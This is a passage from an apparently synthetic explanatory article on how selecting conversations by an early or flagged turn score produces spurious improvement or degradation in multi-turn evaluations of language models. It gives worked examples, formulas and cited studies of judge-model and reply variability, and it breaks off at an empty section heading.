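# Regression to the mean in claims that a model's behaviour worsened or improved over a conversation

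## How choosing conversations by an early score creates a change that did not happen

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme score to score closer to the average on another measurement. The statistician Francis Galton described it in the 1880s while studying human height. It can affect studies of long conversations with AI language models, in which researchers score a model's replies one by one and then report that its behaviour escalated, drifted, degraded or recovered. If they chose the conversations because an early reply scored very high or very low, some or all of that change can appear even though the model behaved the same way throughout.

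A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A per-turn score is a number or pass/fail mark that a test, a person or a judge model gives to one reply. A judge model is a language model that researchers use to score another model's replies. A trajectory claim is a claim that behaviour rose, fell, escalated or recovered over a conversation. The selection rule determines which conversations enter an analysis, and the selection turn is the turn whose score that rule uses.

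### A model that does not change

Suppose a model behaves the same way at every turn of 2,700 conversations, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A conversation's level is the average score its replies would get if its turns could be repeated many times. Levels differ because some users ask for harder things than others. In this example, 900 conversations have a level of 55, another 900 have a level of 70, and the remaining 900 have a level of 85.

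A single turn's score will often differ from the conversation level. This difference is turn noise, whatever its cause. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a better or worse reply. The judge model may score the same reply differently on two readings, or one message may be harder than those around it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the noise is −15, 0 or +15 with equal probability, and independent from one turn to the next.

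A researcher now keeps the 900 conversations with the lowest first scores. Of these, 300 have a level of 55 and scored 40 because they had a bad first turn. The other 600 scored 55; half have a level of 55 and scored exactly at it, and half have a level of 70 and had a bad first turn. The group's first scores average 50. None of its conversations had a good first turn, because even a level-55 conversation with a good first turn scored 70, too high to be selected. Bad first turns are therefore over-represented in the group, and that bad luck does not carry over to the second turn. At the second turn, the noise averages out to zero and the group's scores average 60, the same as its members' levels.

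| Conversations kept | Average score, turn 1 | Average score, turn 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 900 at turn 1 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Middle 900 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Highest 900 at turn 1 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| All 2,700 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The ten-point rise is false change, meaning the part of an observed rise or fall that the selection rule produces without any change in behaviour. A researcher who kept the conversations with the worst starts would report that the model recovers, while one who kept those with the best starts would report that the same model degrades. Choosing conversations by a low second score instead of a low first score also reverses the result. The 900 conversations with the lowest second scores averaged 60 on the first turn and 50 on the second, so they seem to have got worse.

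Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the same effect with schoolchildren. If a large group of children takes two equivalent versions of an aptitude test, ten children picked from among the best on one version will usually do a little worse on the other, while ten from among the worst will, on average, do somewhat better. This happens whichever version the children took first, because the two are equivalent.

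### One conversation, a chosen group, the model

Trajectory claims come in at least three strengths, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A drop from 55 to 40 supports the claim that a particular conversation got worse only if the drop is larger than turn noise would produce, and two scores are not enough to tell whether it is. In the example, every conversation whose score fell had the same underlying level before and after.

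The claim "the conversations that started badly improved" is true of the scores, whose average rose from 50 to 60, but false of the model's behaviour. Readers can't tell this from the two averages alone, because they also need to know how the researcher chose the group.

"The model improves over a conversation" is a claim about the average over all conversations of some kind, so it can be tested with the last row of the table but not the first. A researcher who finds the ten-point rise in the low group and writes that the model tends to recover is generalizing from a selected group to all conversations, usually without noticing.

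A flat average over all conversations does not show whether individual conversations changed. In the full set of 2,700, scores rise in 900 conversations, fall in 900 and stay the same in 900, all because of noise. The average could be just as flat if some conversations really got worse and others really got better. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) retells a 1967 example from Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, who imagined a school that weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year. The boys' average weight does not change, nor does the girls', yet individual children have gained or lost weight.

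### Galton's heights and the flight school

Galton first noticed the pattern in seeds, where large seeds had offspring smaller than themselves and small seeds had larger ones. To study it in people, he collected family records covering 930 adult children of 205 couples, and he reported the results in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (Galton, 1886). He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parental" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children of tall couples were taller than that and children of short couples were shorter, but on average their heights were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents' were.

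Galton also read his table in the other direction, from sons to parents, and found that a man's mid-parent height was only one-third as far from the average as his own. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because an average of two heights varies less than a single height.) He explained the forward reading by saying that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from remoter ancestors, who are on the whole of ordinary height, which dilutes the parents' peculiarity. Inheritance can't explain the backward reading, since sons pass nothing on to their parents. Galton's explanation there was that people of middling height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. The 300 level-70 conversations that fell into the low group after one bad turn did so in the same way.

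The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how readily people supply a cause for regression to the mean. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes a flight school where instructors, on psychologists' advice, praised every well-flown manoeuvre. They later objected that praise made the next attempt worse. In the 1974 version, the instructors add that harsh criticism after a rough landing usually brings a better one, and they conclude that punishment teaches and reward does harm. But a trainee's landings vary and skill grows slowly, so an unusually good landing is usually followed by a poorer one, and an unusually bad landing by a better one, even if the instructor says nothing. The instructors praised only after good landings and scolded only after bad ones, so they never saw what happened after such landings without a comment.

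Kahneman and Tversky put the problem to graduate students in psychology who had studied regression in their statistics courses. None of them gave regression as the answer. They suggested, for example, that praise makes pilots overconfident. In another question, students were told that a randomly selected person had scored 140 on an IQ test and that the score was the sum of a true value and random error. They had to give limits between which the true value lay. Of 108 students, 73 gave limits symmetrical around 140, as if the score were the true value, and only 24 shifted them towards the average.

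The flight school's mistake is easy to repeat in multi-turn tests of language models. If a simulated user complains whenever a reply scores badly, the next reply will on average score better even if the complaint has no effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that complaining helped. Kahneman and Tversky cite a similar pattern from the social sciences, in which training in reading facial expressions seemed to help the trainees who had scored worst beforehand and harm those who had scored best. If researchers insert a reminder of the safety rules mid-conversation and sort the conversations by their scores before it, the reminder will likewise seem to help the lowest-scoring conversations and harm the highest-scoring ones.

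### What regression to the mean does not say

Regression to the mean describes group averages and does not identify a cause. In the low group of 900, the second score is higher than the first in 500 conversations, the same in 300 and lower in 100. Individual conversations do not drift towards 70, and one whose level is 55 will keep scoring around 55 for as long as it lasts.

In a 2026 dispute in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Shiffrin and colleagues wrote that regression to the mean always occurs when two paired measures do not correlate perfectly. A student with an extremely high midterm mark will on average get a less extreme mark in the final, because temporary influences affect both marks and are unlikely to combine in the same way twice. They warned that scientists still regularly invent causes for such patterns.

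Two of the replies bear directly on conversation scores. In *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026) found the account too loose and supplied figures. In their example, parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 2 and 2.8 inches, and their heights have a correlation of 0.5. A parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above average, then has a predicted child of 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted child would be 2.24 inches above average, which is further out than the parent in inches but still closer in standard deviations. Scores that spread out more at later turns could hide a regression effect in the same way.

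Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, argued that regression is a property of certain joint distributions of two measurements, not a tendency of individuals, and that it cannot explain what happened to any one of them. They quoted a 1960 article by Clarke, Clarke and Brown, which said that attributing a shift in test scores to regression, without adding anything else, amounts to saying that the scores shifted because they shifted. Whether an individual seems due to rise or fall also depends on the comparison group. A boy in Lord's school may be heavier than the school average but lighter than the average boy, so he seems due to lose weight by the first comparison and gain it by the second. Kellen and Spektor also denied that regression to the mean is universal, since some distributions show regression away from the mean. One of these is the ex-Gaussian, a lopsided curve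 that psychologists fit to response times.

Kellen and Spektor are right about universality when the question is what to expect after one particular score. But the usual selection rule takes every conversation below a cut-off, and regression to the mean then occurs whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose that the scores of all conversations have the same distribution at both turns, and that we choose the third with the lowest first scores. No group of that size can average less at the second turn than the lowest third of second scores, and that third has the same average as the chosen group had at the first turn. So the chosen group's average must rise, unless the same conversations fill the bottom third both times.

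Both sides are partly right about whether regression explains a change. Regression doesn't explain why one conversation went from 40 to 55. The cause is an unlucky draw of words, a mistake by the judge model or a hard question, and someone would have to find out which. Kahneman and Tversky conceded this in 1973 when they noted that, for two measures with equal spread, explaining regression amounts to explaining why the correlation is less than one. Measurement error need not be the reason. School scales are fairly accurate and the children in Lord's example really did gain and lose weight, so Shiffrin and colleagues go too far if "regression" is taken to mean that nobody changed. Kellen and Spektor similarly object that the essay's reading of Lord's example leads towards implausible claims about how unreliable the measurements are.

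Trajectory claims are usually about a group of conversations rather than a single one. The selection rule and the turn noise together fully explain the group's ten-point rise, and this explanation can be tested by keeping all the conversations, in which case the rise should vanish. *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* (2026) applies the same idea in physics. Analysts sort observations by the strength of the solar wind, and random error in that variable can make the Earth's magnetic response seem to level off in the strongest storms. The warning from Shiffrin and colleagues also applies to groups. The low group's recovery can be explained without supposing that the model learned from its mistakes.

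### Early turns and flagged turns

Researchers select conversations for multi-turn studies in two main ways. In the one described so far, they select on an early turn, usually the first. For example, they might keep conversations that opened with a wrong answer, a refusal or a very low safety score, and follow them forward. The false change then appears between the selection turn and a later turn, and its size depends on how strongly the scores at the two turns correlate across conversations.

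In the other form, the rule selects conversations by a flagged turn, which can fall anywhere and is one whose score crossed a threshold or was the worst in its conversation. Incident reports often start this way, when someone finds an alarming reply and reads backwards to see how the conversation got there. The turns before the flagged turn look better than it does for the same reason as the turns after it. If conversations with a model that never changed are aligned on their worst turns, the model will therefore seem to get worse up to that point and then recover.

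## How large the false change is

The size of the false change depends on how far the selected group's first scores are from the average of all conversations, and on how much of that distance is due to luck on the selection turn. The distance can be measured directly, but the part due to luck has to be estimated, because a score of 40 could come from a hard conversation or from one bad reply. A simple model of scores provides a way to estimate it.

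### Splitting a score into level and noise

Write any per-turn score as a sum of three parts:

score = μ + a + e

Here μ is the average score over all conversations. The part a is how far this conversation's level lies above or below μ, and is the same on every turn. The part e is the turn noise, which averages zero and takes a new value on every turn, unrelated to a and to the noise on other turns. In the previous section's example, where μ was 70, a conversation with a level of 55 and a first score of 40 has a = −15 and e = −15.

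Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. Because a and e are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the variance of a plus the variance of e. Two turns of the same conversation share a and nothing else, so the covariance of their scores is simply the variance of a. Dividing that by the total variance gives the between-turn correlation, which is the correlation, across conversations, of the scores at two given turns:

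r = variance of a / (variance of a + variance of e)

The value of r is 1 if turns never depart from the conversation level, and 0 if all conversations have the same level, since scores then differ only because of noise. In the earlier example, the levels (55, 70 and 85) and the noise (−15, 0 or +15) each have a variance of 150, so r is 0.5. The low group started 20 points below the average and was 10 points below it one turn later, half as far.

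### Predicting a later score from the first

Suppose a conversation's first score is x. Its distance from the average, x − μ, is part level and part noise, and nobody can see the split in a single case. Across many conversations, though, the best straight-line prediction of a from x has a slope equal to the covariance of a and x divided by the variance of x. That covariance is again the variance of a, so the slope is r. The noise on the later turn averages zero and adds nothing, which leaves:

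expected later score = μ + r(x − μ)

Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, state the same equation for patients measured before and after a treatment. They assume that the two measurements have the same mean and variance and together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The straight line is exact under that assumption and otherwise an approximation, which can be poor for very high or very low scores. If later scores spread out more or less than first scores, the slope is r times the later SD divided by the first SD.

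If scores run from 0 to 100 with a mean of 60, an SD of 15 and r = 0.4, conversations that open with a score of 30 will average 60 − 0.4 × 30 = 48 on a later turn. Individual scores will scatter around 48 with an SD of about 13.7, so the equation predicts any one conversation's score poorly. Even so, about nine in ten will score above 30 on that turn.

The equation carries over to groups because it is a straight line. If the selected conversations average m on the selection turn, they will average μ + r(m − μ) later, and the false change is:

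false change = (1 − r)(μ − m)

This works for any selection rule that depends only on the first score, such as choosing everything below 40, everything between 30 and 40, or a random half of the lowest scorers.

### Selecting everything below a cut-off

The usual rule selects every conversation that scores below a cut-off c. If scores follow a normal curve, the average of the selected scores depends only on how extreme the cut-off is. Let z = (c − μ)/SD be the standardised cut-off, which is the number of standard deviations between the cut-off and the mean, negative if the cut-off is below the mean. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the share of conversations the rule selects.

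The average of all standard normal values below z is −φ(z)/Φ(z). To see why, note that the slope of the curve at any point t is −t × φ(t). Summing t × φ(t) over everything to the left of z therefore gives −φ(z), and dividing by the selected share Φ(z) turns this sum into an average. Converted back into score units, the selected group's first scores average μ − SD × φ(z)/Φ(z), so:

false rise = (1 − r) × SD × φ(z)/Φ(z)

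For a group selected above a cut-off, 1 − Φ(z) replaces Φ(z) and the false change is a fall. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an equivalent formula for patients who enter a health programme because their costs or test results are extreme.

In the example with a mean of 60, an SD of 15 and r = 0.4, suppose a researcher keeps the tenth of conversations with the lowest first scores. The cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, or about 40.8. The normal curve's height there is 0.1755, and dividing by the fraction kept, 0.1, gives 1.755. The group's first scores therefore average 60 − 15 × 1.755, or about 33.7. Of the 26.3-point gap between the group and the overall mean, 40% reflects lower conversation levels and 60% reflects bad luck on the first turn. Later scores average about 49.5, a false rise of 15.8 points. The highest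 tenth falls by the same amount, from about 86.3 to 70.5.

In the next table, the mean stays at 60 and the SD at 15, while the other two quantities vary. The four columns on the right give the false rise in points.

| Conversations selected | Average first score | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 48.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest quarter | 40.9 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
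| Lowest tenth | 33.7 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Lowest hundredth | 20.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |

Within a column, every group moves the same share of the way back to the average. At r = 0.4 that share is 60%, whether the group is the lowest half or the lowest hundredth. A stricter cut-off produces a larger false change only because it selects a group that starts further from the average. Even splitting the conversations at the median produces a false rise of 7 points at r = 0.4. The mean of 60 has no effect on the false rise, but doubling the SD doubles every entry.

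Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, a guide for epidemiologists, likewise conclude that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only a group selected on its baseline value. (The same authors published a correction to the guide in 2015, so anyone who takes a formula from it should check both.)

### When scores do not follow a normal curve

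Linden tested the formula on simulated medical costs for populations of 10,000 people. Costs averaged $5,000 in both periods, with an SD of $1,350, and the selected group was the fifth of people with the highest costs. Over 10,000 repetitions, the group's costs fell by an average of $1,418 when the correlation between the two periods was 0.25, by $945 when it was 0.50 and by $473 when it was 0.75. The formula's predictions were within a dollar of all three averages.

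The formula did much worse on real data with a long lower tail. Linden used 118 people from the control group of a health coaching study, who received no coaching and answered the same health survey twice, three months apart. Those who first scored 44.25 or lower on a 0–100 scale of physical health gained 8.3 points, while the formula predicted 3.4. The formula falls short because, with a long lower tail, the selected people start further from the mean than they would in a normal distribution. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Linden reports a mean of 53.1 and an SD of 8.27 for the whole sample, but a low group of 34 people averaging 36.7, as also reported, would make the SD at least 10.5.

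Scores in safety tests often have such a tail, with most replies near the top of the scale and a few near the bottom. A researcher can stop assuming a normal curve and put the group's actual first average into (1 − r)(μ − m). With Linden's figures this gives 4.2 points, which is closer to 8.3 but still only half of it. A single average r can't describe data in which the low scorers' results also vary the most. A model that refuses reliably in easy conversations but inconsistently in hard ones would produce such data, and the formula would understate the false recovery of its worst conversations.

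### What turn noise consists of

Turn noise comes from the tested model's partly random choice of words, the judge model's inconsistency and the differences between user messages. If a second language model plays the user, its random wording makes the messages differ even more. Passing features of a conversation, such as a long pasted document or a brief change of subject, can also affect only one turn.

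A feature that lasts the whole conversation is part of the conversation level instead. If the simulated user is hostile throughout, or the judge model is always strict about medical topics and the whole conversation is medical, the scores of all turns shift together and r goes up.

Researchers commonly reduce random variation in two ways, each of which deals with only one source. To reduce variation in the model's replies, they can set its temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. To reduce variation in the judge model's scores, they can have it score the same reply many times and average the results.

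| Source of turn noise | Tested model at temperature zero | Averaging many readings of the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Reruns give the same reply, but its luck stays | No effect |
| Judge's inconsistency | No effect | Removes it |
| The particular user message | No effect | No effect |
| Passing features of the conversation | No effect | No effect |

Scores can regress to the mean even at temperature zero, where a model gives (nearly) the same reply every time it receives the same text. Rerunning the first turn shows little or no variation, but this doesn't rule out noise, because the second turn is a different text. The most likely reply to the first message may happen to be poor for that conversation, and the most likely reply to the second may be much better. The first score was then unluckily low, and the average score of conversations selected for such scores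 will rise on the second turn.

The same holds for a judge model, as *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows. The study compared human labels with three open models' verdicts on whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. With random sampling turned off, the judges' balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) were 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below the average for single random runs. For every judge, the majority verdict of three random runs beat a single run, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. A judge without sampling repeats the same errors, so running it again doesn't average them out.

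Only noise in the selection turn's score affects the size of the false change. If a researcher selects on a single reading and then averages ten readings of every later reply, the later scores are more precise, but the expected rise does not change.

### How consistently judge models score the same text

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score two replies to each of 29 tasks. Each model scored every reply 50 times on a 10-point scale. Differences between replies accounted for 58% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 77% in GPT-4.1-mini's (intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77). The rest came from variation between repeated scores of the same reply. Across both judges, these repeated scores had an SD of about 0.6 points, so a reply that scored 8 once could have scored 7 or 9 on another run.

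An intraclass correlation like this limits how high r can be. If the judge's inconsistency alone makes up 42% of the variance, the scores of two turns can't correlate above 0.58, whatever the tested model does. Other sources of noise lower r further. In the worked example, judge inconsistency at Yagubyan's two levels would by itself give the lowest tenth a false rise of about 11 or 6 points.

Those ceilings apply only to replies as similar in quality as Yagubyan's. Yagubyan deliberately paired replies of similar quality, so their averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When replies differ so little, even modest noise makes up a large share of the variance. If the true quality of the replies had an SD of 2 points, the same judge noise would make up only 8% of the variance and the ceiling would rise to 0.92. The noise estimate of 0.6 points generalises better than the ceilings, although it also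 comes from two models from one company.

Yagubyan also had the judges pick the better reply of each pair 50 times. Their choices differed from their own majority verdict in 13.3% and 13.9% of trials. At temperature zero, the figures dropped to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

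Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the judges were less consistent when they had to compare conversations. Each judge saw 761 pairs of two-turn conversations from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, and chose the better conversation or declared a tie, three times under identical settings. Agreement across the three runs was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three judges scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 on the summaries. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Choosing between two similar conversations is harder to do consistently than scoring one clear violation, so these figures probably understate how consistent judges are for many trajectory claims.

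Some judging tasks leave almost no room for inconsistency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) mentions a pilot in which 20 responses each received the same score on both occasions. The main task there was close to checking whether certain sentences occur in an answer. The paper also warns that repeating the judgment with the same instruction measures only the randomness of the judge's word choice. A study uses one wording of the scoring instruction, and the judge might rank the same replies differently under another. When Yagubyan reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

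The wording of the judge's instruction contributes to false change only if it affects some turns more than others. An instruction that makes the judge five points stricter on every turn moves all scores equally, so no conversation appears to improve or worsen as a result. An instruction that makes the judge misread a sarcastic reply on one turn adds turn noise, and rescoring that reply a hundred times with the same instruction will repeat the mistake. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for benchmarks in general. Averaging over items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks the variance each contributes, but does not reduce the effects of settings that stay fixed, such as the scoring method.

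A stable average score does not show that the single scores are stable. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini judged 200 instances per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models. If the errors in 200 scores are independent, they largely cancel in the average, so the error of one score is typically about 14 times that of the average. Selection rules use single scores, so a judge good enough to rank models may still be too noisy to pick out bad conversations.

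### How much replies vary between runs

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured variation in models' answers without using a judge model. Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 for single answers and from 0.97 to nearly 1 for accuracy over ten answers.

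These values of r are high largely because so many questions were far too hard or far too easy for the models. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times, so random sampling made no difference to its score on those questions. Although the lowest tenth in the worked example would rise by only about one point with r = 0.96, these values are not good evidence that false change is a minor worry.

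In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to whole conversations. They ran five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten times on each of MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions and five times on each of MindEval's 50 scenarios, in which the model conducts a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient. The same five models judged all the results. The researchers split the variance of each model's scores into four parts: differences between scenarios, differences between runs of the same scenario, differences in the judges' overall strictness, and a residual.

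These parts give a rough estimate of how strongly two runs of one scenario correlate when a single judge scores both. The judge's general strictness doesn't affect this correlation, since it shifts all the scores equally. Dividing the scenario variance by the sum of the scenario, run and residual variances gives 0.32 to 0.50 on MT-Bench, depending on the model, and 0.07 to 0.14 on MindEval. For GPT-5.2 on MindEval, where the estimated correlation is 0.08 and the SD is 0.52, the lowest-scoring tenth of sessions would seem to gain about 0.85 points on a five-point scale when rerun.

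All of these correlations are lower limits. The residual includes both the judge's random inconsistency and a judge's lasting reactions to particular scenarios, which would raise the correlation between two runs. If the whole residual consisted of lasting reactions, every correlation would be at least 0.66. Zhu and colleagues' figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of correlations, and the false change of 0.85 points is an upper limit.

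The MindEval values are low mainly because its scenarios are so similar. They have different patient profiles but are all scored on the same criteria, and scenario variance is far smaller than on MT-Bench. Standardising the conversations in a study is usually good practice, but it removes real differences in level between them. This makes an extreme first score more likely to be due to luck, although the scores also spread out less.

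Setting the temperature to zero would have done little to reduce noise in the strongest models' scores. Zhu and colleagues estimated zero variance between runs on MT-Bench for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaning that any such variation was too small to distinguish from the residual. Any remaining noise in these scores must come from something other than the random choice of words.

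### Why reliability on a benchmark need not carry over

Cacioli's reliabilities describe repeated answers to the same question, and Zhu and colleagues' variances describe repeated runs of the same scenario. A trajectory claim compares two different turns. The question's difficulty stays the same on a rerun, which helps the two scores agree, but between turns it changes with the message and adds noise to the comparison.

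Suppose that, of the variance of 225 in the worked example (the square of the SD of 15), 90 comes from differences in level between conversations, 90 from differences between user messages within a conversation, and 45 from random word choice and judge inconsistency together. If a researcher reruns the first turn of every conversation with the same text before it, the two scores will correlate at (90 + 90)/225 = 0.8. The scores of the first and second turns correlate at only 90/225 = 0.4. With 0.8, the formula predicts a false rise of 5.3 points for the lowest tenth. But the group rises by 15.8 points, and the researcher wrongly reports the other 10.5 as a real recovery.

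Averaging a very large number of replies and readings on the selection turn would reduce the false rise but not eliminate it. The averaging would remove the variance of 45, which raises r to 0.5 and lowers the SD of the first scores to 13.4. The lowest tenth would still show a false rise of 11.8 points, because many of the selected conversations began with a harder message than average.

The correlation between reruns of whole sessions can be higher than r, the correlation between turns in the same sessions, but it can also be lower. If the simulated patient happens to turn hostile early in one MindEval session and stays hostile, all the later scores in that session go down together. This shared drop is part of the conversation level when turns are compared, so it raises r, but it is noise when runs are compared, because the patient may be friendly next time.

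The safest estimate of r comes from an unselected set of conversations of the kind under study, with several turns scored in each. A statistical model that splits the variance between conversations and turns gives r directly. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models encourage users to treat them as companions, has suitable data, with 5 to 12 scored turns from each conversation and 7,516 in total. It analyses the scores turn by turn because a conversation's level can't be separated from the noise with only one score. *Stable Personas* (2026) applies a similar statistical model to 1,370 conversations in which language models play people with ADHD, with ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18.

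Even a direct estimate of r depends on which conversations are included. The *CoMPASS* analysis first removes differences between the tested models and between types of conversation, so the share of the remaining variation that it attributes to the conversation applies to one model in one type of conversation. A researcher who pools ten models of very different quality and selects the conversations that start worst will find a higher r, because the weak models score low on every turn.

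The two-component model also gives every pair of turns the same correlation, but in real conversations neighbouring turns may resemble each other more than distant ones. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this dependence by correlating a metric's value on each turn with its value on the turn before. If the correlation weakens with distance, the size of the false change depends on how many turns separate the two scores.

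## What happens on the turns after the first: a single jump, a slow return, or none

The two-turn formula from the previous section gives the expected score on one later turn, but researchers who select conversations by their first score usually plot every later turn. The shape of the curve depends on how strongly the score on each later turn correlates with the first score. A group that starts far below the average can jump part of the way back and stay there, climb for many turns, stay where it is, or jump up and then fall again.

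### Selection happens only once

Applying the two-turn formula repeatedly makes it look as if a group must end up at the mean, which isn't necessarily true. Suppose r is 0.4 and a group's first scores average 30 points below the mean of all conversations. The formula puts the group 12 points below the mean at turn 2. Applying it again to each result gives 4.8 points below at turn 3 and 1.9 at turn 4.

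Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980), in *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, showed that this is generally an error, which they called the expectation fallacy. The researcher selects once, at turn 1, so the prediction for any later turn t has to use the correlation between turn 1 and turn t:

expected distance from the mean at turn t = r(1, t) × distance from the mean at turn 1

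Like the two-turn formula, this needs adjusting if the spread of scores at turn t differs from the spread at turn 1. With a fixed conversation level and independent turn noise, r(1, t) is 0.4 for every later turn, and the two calculations first give different results at turn 3.

| Points from the mean | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken: formula applied repeatedly | −30 | −12 | −4.8 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
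| Correct: correlation with turn 1 | −30 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

Of the 30 points, 12 reflect low conversation levels and 18 reflect bad luck on turn 1, which doesn't carry over to turn 2. The group's average therefore rises to 12 points below the mean at turn 2 and regresses no further. If a researcher instead picked a group at turn 2 for scoring 12 points below the mean, its average would rise at turn 3, because the group would include conversations that were unlucky on turn 2.

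Applying the formula repeatedly is correct only if the scores follow a Markov process, meaning that once the current score is known, earlier scores don't help predict later ones. If each score is a fixed level plus noise, earlier scores do help, because each is another measurement of the same level.

Selecting conversations again by their turn 2 scores can restart the effect, and the scores don't always move towards the overall mean. Nesselroade and colleagues considered people whose first score was extreme and whose second was exactly at the mean. In the example here, the best prediction of the distance from the mean on turn 3 is the sum of the first two distances multiplied by r/(1 + r), or about 0.29. Conversations that scored 30 points below the mean and then exactly at the mean will average 8.6 points below it on turn 3. A researcher who had labelled them "recovered" after turn 2 would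 report a relapse. Conversations that scored 30 points below the mean on both turns will average 17.1 points below it on turn 3, so even requiring two bad turns in a row produces a false recovery.

### Five paths from the same starting point

The next table shows what happens to a group that starts 30 points below the mean, under five assumptions about how scores change. In each case, the SD at turn 1 is 15 and the mean of all conversations stays the same.

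| How scores develop | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, independent noise (r = 0.4) | −30 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| First-order process (0.8) | −30 | −24 | −19.2 | −15.4 | −12.3 | 0 |
| Fixed level, fading state and noise | −30 | −18 | −15.6 | −13.7 | −12.1 | −6 |
| Random walk, no measurement error | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
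| Growing differences, with noise | −30 | −15 | −18 | −21 | −24 | Keeps falling |

In a first-order process, each turn's distance from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous turn's distance plus a new random disturbance. The fraction here is 0.8. A user's irritation that wears off over several messages might produce scores like these. The correlation with turn 1 is 0.8 at turn 2, 0.64 at turn 3 and 0.51 at turn 4, so repeated multiplication gives the right answer and the group does eventually return to the mean. (A negative fraction, which Nesselroade and colleagues also considered, makes the group swing above and below the mean in shrinking steps. This could happen if users tend to follow a hard question with an easy one.)

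Real conversations probably combine these components. In the third row, 20% of the variance comes from a permanent level, 50% from a state that fades by a fifth each turn, and 30% from independent noise. The group jumps at turn 2 when the noise disappears, then climbs slowly as the state fades, and levels off 6 points below the mean.

By turn 5, the first three groups are within half a point of one another. Scores from turns 1 and 5 alone can't distinguish them, although one group has been flat since turn 2, another will keep rising to the mean, and the third will stop halfway.

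In a random walk, each score is the previous score plus a step that is equally likely to go up or down. The group's average therefore stays at −30, but the scores of all conversations spread out. If the steps have an SD of 9, the SD of all scores grows from 15 at turn 1 to 23.4 at turn 5, and the group moves from 2 SDs below the mean to 1.3. Furby (1973), in *Interpreting Regression toward the Mean in Developmental Research*, defined regression in SD units, and by that definition this group regresses even though its average doesn't change. A researcher who standardises the scores of each turn separately would plot a recovery that doesn't appear in the raw scores.

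The last row shows egression, Nesselroade and colleagues' term for movement away from the mean. They had in mind children whose early advantages or disadvantages lead to more of the same. In a conversation, mistakes might lead to further mistakes. The row assumes that each conversation's level moves away from the mean by a quarter of its original distance every turn. The group's level falls from 12 points below the mean at turn 1 to 24 points below it at turn 5, so its behaviour has become 12 points worse. But its scores rose from −30 to −24, because 18 points of bad luck disappeared after turn 1. A researcher comparing the first turn with the last would report a six-point improvement.

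### What the shape of the curve indicates

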